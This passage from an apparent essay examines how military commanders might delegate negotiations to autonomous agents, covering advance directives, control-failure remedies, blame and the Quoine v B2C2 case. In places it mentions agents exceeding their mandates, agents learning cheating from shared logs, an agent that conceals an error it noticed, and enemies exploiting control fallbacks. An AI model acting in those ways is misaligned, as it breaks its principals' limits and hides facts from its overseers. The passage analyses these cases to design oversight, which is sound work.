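If the order at the bridge is "always let medical traffic cross first", a human has already made the decision, whereas "get the best terms you can" lets the agents decide whether the wounded wait. "Concede up to 20 minutes" falls between the two, and van Diggelen and colleagues accept that only expert judgement can tell whether a machine with that much freedom is making the decision or carrying out a human's.

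They recommend settling as much as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes, because early decisions allow time for thought and late ones use fresher information. They also describe ten patterns for dividing work between humans and machines, six of which offer ways to handle the crossing.

| Pattern | At the bridge | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides beforehand, and the machine obeys | B's commander sets the ten-minute limit | Orders that still fit at 10:00 |
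| Several humans decide beforehand | Brigade ranks the traffic, and B's commander sets a limit within that ranking | Orders that agree with one another |
| A human decides beforehand and confirms at the end | The agents find terms within the limits, and B's commander approves them | A radio link and 12 minutes |
| A human watches and takes over | B's commander follows the talks and steps in when the wounded come up | A link and constant attention |
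| The machine recognises a moral question and asks | B's agent asks when a delay could harm another unit | Information about C |
| The machine settles the moral question itself | B's agent weighs A's wounded against C's need | Information about C, and a model of the commander's values |

Only the first two patterns and the last work without a radio. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider the technology for the last immature, which leaves orders given beforehand. The soldiers in their virtual-reality exercise pointed out that missions seldom go entirely to plan, so such orders need to answer a range of "what if" questions.

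### Directives written in advance

Patients use advance care directives to state which treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a similar *advance control directive* for autonomous systems that act too fast, too slowly or in numbers too large for a human to follow.

Before signing the directive, the commander practises with the system in simulations slow enough for people to follow. For agents that settle a crossing in seconds, this would mean slowing the negotiation down and examining each offer. Legal advisers, engineers and operational experts help to assess the scenarios, and the commander uses the results to decide what the system may do alone. Devitt stresses that the commander needs all the relevant facts. A patient's directive is invalid if the doctors misled the patient, and likewise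 a commander given only selected facts cannot be morally responsible for what the directive permits.

Devitt lists nine kinds of content:

- a description of the system
- the conditions in which it can operate
- the missions it may carry out
- legal obligations
- the commander's goals, values and accepted risks
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures
- plans for damaged vehicles
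- the records it must keep

A negotiating agent would need a further entry, on what it may promise another commander's agent and what it may accept in return.

A directive also has to cover inaction. Devitt gives the example of an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded ship and could help only by revealing its own position. At the bridge, an agent that obeys the ten-minute limit leaves wounded people waiting for 20 minutes.

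Devitt reports that advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that a large body of evidence shows no link between directives and the outcomes that matter. Patients' choices near the end of life change quickly with their condition, and few conversations cover every way an illness might develop. Devitt answers that a commander can restrict a machine to a few functions and that the machine's commitments will not change. This makes B's agent easier to plan for than a patient, but doesn't make A's offers easier to foresee.

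### A vehicle that exceeds its limit

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's term for something closer to ordinary military practice. Many Western armies delegate through commander's intent, which they call *mission command*, and Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this to autonomous vehicles. They argue that constant supervision removes the advantage of autonomy and relies on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

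Their example is a fictional driverless vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered track, and a well-hidden path that is steep and slow. The commander picks the track and puts concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats its orders back before it leaves.

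On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, which it reports without asking for guidance. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander learns of this partway through and approves.

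Hepworth and colleagues consider this correct behaviour because the vehicle broke a limit to fulfil the commander's intent. They conclude that, of the six principles of mission command they examined, all but mutual trust can apply to machines. But they wrote the story themselves, and in it the soldier stays stable and the detour is clear. The story illustrates their proposal well but gives no evidence of how often a real vehicle would judge correctly.

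The excess was also small. The vehicle could have added three minutes to a one-hour journey without consulting anyone, and the detour added just over four. B's agent would exceed its limit by half if it accepted the 15-minute detour.

Suppose B's radio fails and B's agent follows the same principle, with the order "Reach the site before C needs you". If the agent knows C's deadline, it can refuse the detour when C is waiting and accept it otherwise, which is better than any fixed limit. If it doesn't know the deadline, it may harm C by accepting a detour that it thinks serves the mission. A strict ten-minute limit would have prevented that harm. A commander should therefore let an agent put intent above a limit only if the agent has the facts that the intent refers to.

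Late approval is also worth less at the bridge than in the story, where the commander could still have recalled the vehicle. If B's commander learns of the detour at 10:05 and orders the engineers back, they reach the bridge at 10:10, wait for A to clear it at 10:20, and end up 20 minutes late instead of 15. So by the time the commander hears of the agreement, the best choice is to let it stand.

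### Limits as an extension of the will

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a machine can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can reach it. Wood writes mainly about weapons, but the argument applies to any autonomous system. A machine carries out processes that people have set in motion. Users who understand it can rule out unwanted results by choosing its equipment, where and when to use it, and the criteria it applies. If they can reasonably foresee what it will then do, the machine extends their will, even though chance may affect the result.

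Wood illustrates this with an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition comes to a meeting and finds the room too cold. The thermostat has no information about his condition, but it does what its owner set it to do. Wood concludes that the owner had control and used it badly, perhaps out of forgetfulness.

C is in the colleague's position. On Wood's account, if B's commander allows 20 minutes for a detour that harms C, B's agent was under control throughout. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that control was missing, because the agent could not respond to C's need. Wood objects that this standard is too strict, since people plainly control many devices that cannot respond to reasons of any kind. Both views lead to similar practical advice, since a commander who could have asked about C should have done so. They differ most when nobody could have known about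 C's need. The system is then still defective under the tracking condition, whereas on Wood's account the harm is bad luck.

Another commander's agent is a harder case than a cold room. B's commander can limit the possible results, but A's agent helps to determine which of them occurs. Wood points out that a marksman still has control over a weapon when there is wind. But A's agent, unlike wind, can adjust to B's plans by looking for B's limit and pushing B's agent towards it. In the tests of language-model agents described earlier, the opposing program offered exactly the limit that an agent had revealed.

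B's commander should therefore judge a mandate by the worst agreement it permits. "Concede up to 20 minutes" permits a 20-minute wait in return for nothing. "Take the detour only if A lends the carrier until evening" permits nothing worse than a 15-minute delay with a carrier worth 30 points. If the commander would willingly sign the worst agreement, it makes little difference to B that A's agent helped choose it. By this test, the second mandate extends the commander's will and the first probably doesn't.

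Even the better mandate cannot ensure that A's commander hands over the carrier at noon, so B's commander may have only a promise of the exchange they intended.

Wood's argument also excludes machines that learn while in use, because users cannot foresee what such machines will do. This could rule out language-model agents that learn misconduct from a shared log, as in the cheating experiments described earlier, unless B's commander denies them access to the log.

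### Approval that is only a signature

Orders given beforehand leave much uncertain, but Michael Carey, who leads the American Society for AI, disputes that it is safer to have a human approve each agreement. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he argues that an operator who approves a machine's proposals within seconds is only signing off on the machine's choice, not exercising judgement. Wood makes the related point that people tend to defer to software that recommends what to do, and because the recommendation comes first, it shapes how they think about everything that follows. Wood calls this offloading the will, and it can happen even when a human makes every final choice.

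Approval can also come too late to matter. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University observe that automated steps have often narrowed the choices before anyone asks a human. By the time B's commander receives the question about the detour, both columns have stopped. Annett and Giordano would translate the commander's intent into limits and weights that guide every earlier step. From the start of the talks, B's agent could then weigh each minute of delay to a medical column.

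Approval can be more than a formality, though. In the rescue game described earlier, headquarters improved some of the agent's proposals with the help of a map that showed what the players were doing. To do the same, B's commander would need similar information, such as the arrival times of every unit that depends on the engineers.

Orders given beforehand can also become a formality. A busy commander may sign whatever default mandate the manufacturer supplies, and Devitt warns against letting serious decisions turn into box-ticking. Devitt recommends practice in simulation to prevent this. A force could check whether the practice has worked by asking commanders to predict what their agents will do in several trial negotiations, since a commander who cannot predict a detour has not really authorised it.

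### Facts that nobody foresaw

A directive written at 9:00 cannot mention a need that arises at 9:50. Baum and colleagues accept that rules alone are not enough. In their scheme, the principal also sets conditions on which the agent must stop and ask, then inspects the records afterwards and improves the rules. They would add to B's orders a condition such as "ask before you accept any delay unless headquarters has confirmed that no unit is waiting". This covers C without naming it, but it also brings back the 12-minute wait on every day when the confirmation is missing. Inspection helps only after C has been harmed once.

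They also explain why a human deputy would need fewer such conditions. Subordinates learn what matters from training and from working with their superiors, and a commander can ask whether they see the point of an order. An AI agent may answer the same question well but still not act accordingly.

Carey suggests that each order should apply to a specific place and expire at a set time. A commander divides the map into areas and decides how much freedom machines have in each, and for how long. The machine stores these limits and can apply them without radio contact, using its own clock and navigation. When the period ends, it switches to its most restrictive settings until it receives new ones. Carey designed the scheme for armed drones, but it would suit the bridge, where an order could be "At this crossing, between 10:00 and 10:30, give way to medical traffic for up to 15 minutes."

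Renewing orders at short intervals reduces the risk that they rest on old information. If B's commander renews the orders every 15 minutes, and C's need arises ten minutes before the columns meet, the chance of a renewal in those ten minutes is two in three. That renewal helps only if someone has told B's commander about C by then.

When a drone's orders to attack expire, it can hold its fire, which usually leaves things as they are. A negotiating agent has no equally safe default, because giving way and refusing can both do harm. If B's orders expire and the agent falls back on refusing every delay, B crosses first and the medical column loses 60 points.

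### Six ways to lose control

The arguments so far assume that an agent follows its orders as the commander meant them. Sahoo lists six ways this can fail in modern AI agents and proposes a remedy for each. The bridge examples below show how these failures might affect a negotiation.

| Failure | Possible example at the bridge | Sahoo's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misinterprets an order | It treats "give way to medical traffic" as covering a supply truck that carries some bandages | Test its understanding of typical orders before use, including with false information planted by a test team |
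| It accepts a correction but hardly changes | Told to stop conceding delays, it concedes detours instead | Measure how much of the intended change takes place |
| It trusts its own evidence over the commander's | The commander reports that the detour is flooded, but it relies on an older map | Make it report its sources and confidence, and obey explicit overrides |
| Small steps add up to something irreversible | It concedes five minutes to one column after another | Give it a budget for irreversible steps, after which it must ask |
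| The commander's picture of events is out of date | The commander sends new orders for the bridge when the engineers are already on the detour | Require regular status reports, and allow only reversible actions if one is missed |
| Several agents provoke one another | One odd offer makes the other agents defensive, and they stop accepting corrections | Have agents report odd behaviour to people, and isolate those that no longer respond |

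The budget limits the combined effect of many small actions, which an ordinary limit misses. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible), and the scores add up. If a five-minute delay scores 0.2 and the budget is 1, the agent must stop and ask after the fifth such delay. A budget like this would have stopped the office assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times.

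Sahoo also combines six measurements, one for each failure, into a score for the quality of control. The score equals the lowest of the six, so good results on five cannot make up for a bad result on the other. As the score falls, the agents lose freedom in stages. In Sahoo's illustration, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data. One drone acknowledges an order to ignore the false target but makes only 40 per cent of the intended change. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions. It recovers after the commander resets the drone's beliefs. Sahoo made up these figures to show how the method works, and notes that the measurements still need calibration and that the extra monitoring could overload operators.

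At the bridge, B's headquarters could apply these remedies to B's agent but could not reset or isolate A's. The six measurements also do not cover harm to outsiders. An agent that interprets a 20-minute limit correctly, accepts every correction and reports on time would get an excellent score even if it made the engineers late for C.

The proposals also conflict over what should happen when the radio fails. The vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story gains freedom when it loses contact, while Sahoo's agents lose freedom. If the longest acceptable silence is 30 minutes, Sahoo's measurement for status reports falls steadily from 1 to 0 over that time. After 12 minutes without contact, an agent may take only reversible actions, and after 24 minutes it may take none on its own. This rule suits a supply vehicle that can safely park and wait, but it could leave a wounded soldier stranded in a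 vehicle beside a fallen tree.

Two columns at a bridge cannot wait without loss, so B's commander has to state beforehand what the agent should do if nobody answers. But an enemy may exploit that order. Sahoo warns that attackers could deliberately trigger the restrictions on an agent. If B's agent refuses all delays whenever it loses contact, an enemy can hold up A's wounded by jamming B's radio.

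## Who is responsible when neither commander took part

At 9:00, B's commander, tired of refused trades, raises the agent's limit from 10 minutes to 20. At 9:50, C tells the joint headquarters above all three units that it needs the engineers on time, but headquarters has no procedure for passing such news to the agents. At 10:00, the agents agree that the medical column will cross first and lend its carrier, and the engineers take the detour. C's soldiers spend an extra 15 minutes on an exposed road, where enemy shelling wounds two of them. Both agents keep to their mandates, and neither commander sees the agreement before it takes effect.

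Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer robots* that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. Sparrow has enemy casualties in mind, but C's wounded are surely just as entitled to know.

Devitt's chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of humans and AI cites the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI (2023), which distinguishes causing an event from being morally answerable for it, being legally liable for it, and having had a duty to do something about it. B's commander helped cause C's losses by raising the limit. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends on what they knew and could have done.

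### What each candidate knew

On Devitt's account, people deserve blame only if they did something faulty that contributed significantly to the harm. They must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Ignorance is no excuse for people who kept themselves uninformed. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, an essay on failures in large organisations, adds that officials can be responsible for a particular mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

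| Candidate | Knew | Could foresee | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's commander | Where the engineers were going, and the 20-minute limit | That some unit might be waiting for them | The limit and its conditions |
| A's commander | How urgent A's own journey was | That B would lose time, but not who else would suffer | What A's agent asked for and offered |
| Joint headquarters | That both columns used agents and, from 9:50, that C needed the engineers | That agents would make deals at the expense of units outside the talks | The rules for every agent, and where news of a new need goes |
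| Developers | That the agent counts only its own side's losses | That users would forget other units | The settings, defaults and warnings |

B's commander could not have known at 9:00 about a need that arose at 9:50. But other units are usually waiting for engineers, so a commander who lets an agent delay them by 20 minutes should expect this to hurt another unit eventually. Devitt calls it reckless to foresee a harm and do nothing to prevent it, and negligent not to consider a probable harm at all. If the morning's orders had listed C, B's commander would have been either reckless or negligent.

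Without such orders, B's commander could have foreseen the harm and still been right to run the risk, if the only options were to accept every detour or refuse every detour. On the earlier figures, where C needs the engineers on one day in ten, accepting every detour loses 45 points on average and refusing every detour loses 60.

The option of a two-minute check with headquarters changes that judgement. If B's agent could make that check, and headquarters always knew about C, the average loss would fall to 27.5 points. B's commander could have asked for such a check, but only headquarters could have provided it. Headquarters had also allowed the agents to trade crossings, and only headquarters had heard from C. Ten minutes may have been too little time to improvise a warning, so its main fault was having no procedure, which it could have set up weeks before. On these facts, headquarters deserves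 more of the blame than B's commander.

A's commander is the least responsible. The medical column gained from the deal, but gaining from a harm does not by itself put someone at fault for it. A's agent contributed, because B's agent would not have taken the detour without the offer of the carrier. Still, A's commander could reasonably assume that B's side knew who was waiting for B's engineers. That defence would fail if A's commander had known about C, or had let the agent exaggerate the number of wounded. Even if A's commander is blameless, A has some reason to help repair the damage, for example by sending a medical team to C.

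The developers can cite the manual in their defense. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains that a manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its user, because it tells the user what the machine will do in normal operation. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. B's agent worked as specified. If its developers made clear that it ignores units outside the talks, the people who sent it out anyway accepted that risk. If the developers hid the limitation, or set 20 minutes as a default without saying how it might affect others, they share the blame.

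### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that even careful investigators will find no one responsible for what certain machines do. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.

Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. In a second example, the vehicle steers itself and learns from pictures of the ground it has already crossed. It falls into a hole because of something it learned on Mars. Its operator gave no command that caused the fall, and its programmer can say that the learning method was sound.

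Another of Matthias's examples is closer to a delayed column. A lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias calls such cases a *responsibility gap* because nobody has enough control over what the machine does to take responsibility for it. Such errors are also hard to eliminate, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

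Sparrow's much graver example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own and with full information. Its programmers could neither predict nor control that choice, so Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for children who have left home. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for the shells that miss, but shells do not select their targets. If the aircraft really does, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer and a machine cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

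Neither argument fits the bridge case well. B's agent had learned nothing since it received its orders, and it chose only among delays that its commander had allowed. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that Sparrow's argument covers only machines that can choose their own ends but cannot suffer. No military robot in existence at the time met that description.

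A language-model agent is closer to Matthias's lift. Liu's tests showed that such an agent may exceed its authority. If B's agent had conceded 15 minutes against a limit of ten, B's commander could not have predicted that particular breach. But a commander who has seen the test results knows roughly how often breaches happen and can add code that blocks them. Similarly, an artillery officer cannot say where each shell will land but knows how widely they scatter. The comparison fails when nobody has measured the agent's error rate. Measuring it is difficult for a negotiating agent because the rate may depend on the other side's agent, which B cannot test.

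### Many hands

A responsibility gap can also open because too many people were involved, even if every machine is predictable. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Punishing only the organisation treats its careful and careless members alike, but individual punishment may fall on people who could not have prevented the harm.

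Thompson thinks investigators can trace responsibility to individuals more often than they usually do, and rejects the common excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". B's commander, for example, might say that any officer would have widened the limit after a week of refused trades. If that excuse worked for one officer, it would work for all of them, and nobody would ever be responsible.

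Responsibility is also easier to trace when the outcome is described precisely. The wounding of two soldiers has many causes, including enemy shelling, but the failure to check whether a unit was waiting for the engineers has fewer, and they lead to the headquarters staff who wrote the agents' rules.

Sometimes the individual faults still add up to far less than the damage. For these cases, Thompson proposes holding people responsible for the design of the organisation. An organisation should name specific people to look for defects in its structure and correct or report them, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it.

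A joint headquarters could give an officer the job of reviewing the agreements between all the columns' agents, with the authority to change the rules. That officer may have a fair excuse the first time the agents make a third unit late, but not if it happens again in the same way.

An inquiry may prefer to blame "the system". The 9/11 Commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that listing culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks this omission did serious harm, because an account that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for later officials.

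### The nearest human

The public usually assigns blame quickly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that blame tends to fall on the person closest to the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

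Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then jammed open, and backup water couldn't get in because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Thinking there was too much water, the operators shut off the emergency pumps and made the accident much worse.

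Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed "human error". Later accounts added that managers had ignored filter problems for weeks and told workers to cut corners on tests. The operators did make serious mistakes, but their instruments were misleading.

Elish also mentions the driver who was supposed to supervise a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

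Suppose a lieutenant at B's headquarters had been watching eight negotiations at once, with a button to stop any of them. If the screen showed only times and prices, and the agents settled within seconds, the lieutenant could not have protected C, but would still be an obvious person to blame for C's losses. Devitt uses "cooked apples" for good people whom an organisation has put where they cannot decide well, and expects society to punish them after an incident. An investigator should therefore establish what the lieutenant could see, and how long they had to act, before asking why they did nothing. Adding a human supervisor who lacked the information and time to intervene would not make C safer, though it would give the public someone to blame.

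### Choosing, sharing and signing in advance

One reply to the responsibility gap is that somebody always chose to delegate. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Carey argues that responsibility lies in the choices people make beforehand. On warships with the Aegis air-defence system, the commander selects the rules under which the system fires rather than approving every interception. Carey wants a record of who made each such choice, when, and based on what safety rating. Investigators could then ask whether the rating was honest and whether the choice suited the situation.

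In the bridge case, B's record would show that its commander set 20 minutes at 9:00 and had no information about C. A's record would show an order to seek the crossing. Each commander made one of these choices, but neither chose the agreement that resulted from combining them. If anyone chose that combination, it was whoever allowed the two agents to negotiate, so headquarters would need a record of that decision too.

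Responsibility can also be divided. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. In B's column, the officer who approved the agent would answer for its reliability, the staff for its default settings and B's commander for the limit. This works well as long as A and B answer to a common superior. If they belong to different countries, each chain of command can account for its own half of the bargain, but there may be no superior who can account for both.

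Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, even if that person did not cause it. They call this a "blank check". In return for the prestige of the office, the person gives up some control over their own future. Champagne and Tonkens admit that this looks like scapegoating, but reply that informed consent makes it fair.

A general who had signed such a check would have to answer to C's wounded, which is better than having no one to ask. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, and the procedure would still be missing after the general was punished. Thompson also warns that officials sometimes "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. The proposal would be more useful if the same general could suspend the agents and change their rules. The general would then have a strong personal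 reason to find out whom the agreements hurt, and the power to act on it.

### When a commander's failure is a crime

International criminal law already holds commanders responsible for some harms they did not order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out when this applies to military commanders.

| Element | At the bridge |
|---|---|
| The commander's forces committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction, such as a war crime | Making a friendly unit wait is not one |
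| The commander had effective command or authority over those forces, and effective control | Each commander controls one column |
| The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known | Neither commander knew about the agreement |
| The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the competent authorities | B's commander could have set a stricter limit, but there was no crime to prevent |
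| The crime resulted from a failure to control the forces properly | A loose mandate did contribute to the delay |

A bad timetable almost never meets the first element, but it could if people used it to commit a crime. For example, B's officers might use the agent's schedules to keep food out of a besieged town in order to starve its civilians, which is a war crime. If B's commander saw a week of logs in which every food convoy had to turn back, and did nothing, Article 28 could apply.

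Even then, prosecutors would have to show what the commander could realistically have done. In 2018, the Court's Appeals Chamber acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. A majority of the judges found that the trial court had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding troops from another country.

The Court can try only human beings, and most of its crimes require intent and knowledge. If an agent blocked the food convoys and no person meant it to, there might be no underlying crime for which a commander could be responsible. Devitt cites an argument by Miller that commanders must keep enough control to prevent and suppress violations by their forces. For an agent that schedules convoys, this would at least require someone to read the logs.

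National military law also covers less serious failures. In the United States, for example, a service member who neglects a duty can be guilty of dereliction even if no war crime follows. B's commander could face this charge if standing orders required a check on dependent units before any route change. Without such an order, prosecutors would struggle to identify a duty the commander had neglected.

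### One nation's software, another nation's aircraft

In a reconnaissance scenario from a NATO workshop, one nation's software assigns tasks to another nation's aircraft, which shows how decisions can be spread across people and nations. Somebody in the first nation has to rank what is worth observing, and somebody has to turn that ranking into software settings. An officer in the second nation has to make the aircraft available and decide what it may not do. The aircraft's crew or remote operator has to accept each task, and an analyst, perhaps from a third nation, has to interpret the pictures for the commander who will act on them.

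Suppose the software moves the aircraft from a quiet road to a higher-ranked target, and an enemy ambushes a convoy on the road an hour later. The operator who accepted the new task was the last person who could have refused it, but had no information about the convoy. The person who set the ranking may have done so a week earlier. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) describes agency in such systems as distributed, meaning that the capacity to decide and act arises from the way people and machines work together across networked systems. Bode warns that attention to a human's final approval distracts from earlier steps, such as the preparation of data. People are still responsible, because they chose the ranking and the settings, but an investigation should start with those choices rather than with the operator.

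When the commanders serve different countries, those countries may be responsible. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributed to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributed to it even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The articles do not mention software, but a state whose army uses an agent could hardly avoid responsibility by showing that the agent had exceeded the limit set for it.

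Article 6 deals with lent organs, meaning parts of one state, such as a military unit, that work for another. The borrowing state is responsible for what the organ does while exercising that state's governmental authority. According to the Commission's commentary, the organ must act under the borrower's exclusive direction and control, so ordinary cooperation between allies does not qualify. If the second nation's officers can still refuse a task, that nation remains responsible for its aircraft, even though foreign software sets the route. Likewise, A remains responsible for its carrier if the crew still takes orders from A. When an international organisation such as NATO borrows the unit, separate articles from 2011 apply, and the test is whether the organisation has effective control over the unit's conduct.

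Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act shares responsibility if it knows the circumstances and if the act would also be unlawful for the helper. The commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act. Suppose the second nation's aircraft finds a target that the first nation then attacks unlawfully. If the aircraft's pictures went straight from one system to the other, perhaps nobody in the second nation knew what they were for. Automatic exchange could protect a state from responsibility by keeping its officials ignorant, and lawyers disagree about whether deliberate ignorance should count as knowledge.

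Several states can also be responsible for the same wrongful act. Under Article 47, the injured state can pursue any of them but cannot recover more than it lost. If each state commits a separate wrong and the wrongs together cause the damage, each is responsible for its own wrong. The commentary's example is the Corfu Channel case, in which British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning.

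C's situation resembles this case in that headquarters knew of C's need and didn't warn the columns. But Albania had a legal duty to warn passing ships, whereas allies seldom owe one another a legal duty to arrive on time, so a late column will rarely make a state legally responsible. Even where a duty exists, the allies may have agreed not to enforce it. Under the 1951 agreement on the status of NATO forces, members waive claims against one another for the injury or death of their own service personnel on duty. If A, B and C came from three NATO countries, C's government could not claim compensation from the other two for its two wounded soldiers and would have to pay for their care itself.

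## How law treats agreements made by software

Civil courts have already considered whether an agreement binds two companies when only their programs made it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to cancel trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price.

### Thirteen trades in one night

Quoine ran the exchange and also placed most of its standing offers, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that calculated its own prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, realised that there might one day be too few offers, so he gave the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, that it sold. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

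On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program, which lost its connection to the other exchanges and stopped placing offers. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off. Over the next six days, the remaining offers ran out. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin elsewhere.

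At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms of use, a completed order was irreversible. Quoine stated in a risk notice on its website that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that this notice was not part of the contract.

### Whose knowledge counts

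All five appeal judges accepted that the programs had made valid contracts, although no person knew of the trades or their terms in advance. They disagreed about whether a mistake allowed Quoine to cancel the contracts. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably.

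Nobody at B2C2 was watching during the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Four of the judges reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer built it to do, so they examined what Boonen knew. They considered the whole period from when he wrote the program until the trades, because someone might discover a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it.

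The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They found that he included the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He learned of the breakdown only after the trades, so his email came too late to count against him. The majority added that the two customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The customers were not mistaken about the price, which the programs had set as designed.

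Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that this test would almost never help the victim of a computer fault, because a programmer cannot foresee the particular breakdown. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market, which could be seen from Boonen's email. Mance would have let Quoine cancel, since B2C2 would only have lost a windfall and nobody claimed that cancelling would harm anyone else. The majority replied that both sides had chosen a way of trading that gave them no final chance to check the terms, and that a court should not add one.

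The two approaches would also lead to different results at the bridge. Suppose A's agent loses its connection to the medical log and uses a preset value of "no wounded". It lets B cross first and lends B the carrier for nothing, which loses A 70 points. On the majority's reasoning, the agreement would probably stand if nobody on B's side knew of the fault before the agents agreed. On Mance's reasoning, A could take the carrier back, because any officer who saw a column full of wounded give up the first crossing and the carrier would realise that something had failed.

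Between partners, Mance's rule seems better, because B's commander has no wish to profit from A's broken connection. But A would recover only the 10 points it loses through the loan, since nobody can return the 20 minutes. A might not recover even those points if B had already promised the carrier to another unit, because Mance would protect outsiders who had relied on the deal. The rule also works only for obvious errors, such as a price 250 times too high. A delay five minutes over a secret limit looks like an ordinary concession.

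### Agents that learn

The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic. A language-model agent can give different answers to the same message, and nobody has chosen its offers in advance. The company that trained the model has no information about the bridge, and B's commander may have written only a few sentences of instructions. The trial judge in the Singapore case expected the law to develop further for cases where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

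A court could still use the part of the majority's approach that covers what "the person running the algorithm" knew. If B's commander told the agent to find and exploit errors in other units' messages, the commander would have had the relevant kind of mistake in mind, even without foreseeing this one.

The harder case is an agent that discovers the error by itself. Suppose B's agent writes in its working notes that A's casualty figure looks wrong and that it should accept quickly, but no person on B's side knows this. If a lieutenant had negotiated for B, a court would normally treat B as knowing what the lieutenant noticed. If courts don't extend that rule to software, B would be better off with an agent that notices errors and doesn't report them. Mance's test avoids the problem because it depends on what a reasonable person would have thought, not on what a program can be said to know.

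### Who answers for the program's promise

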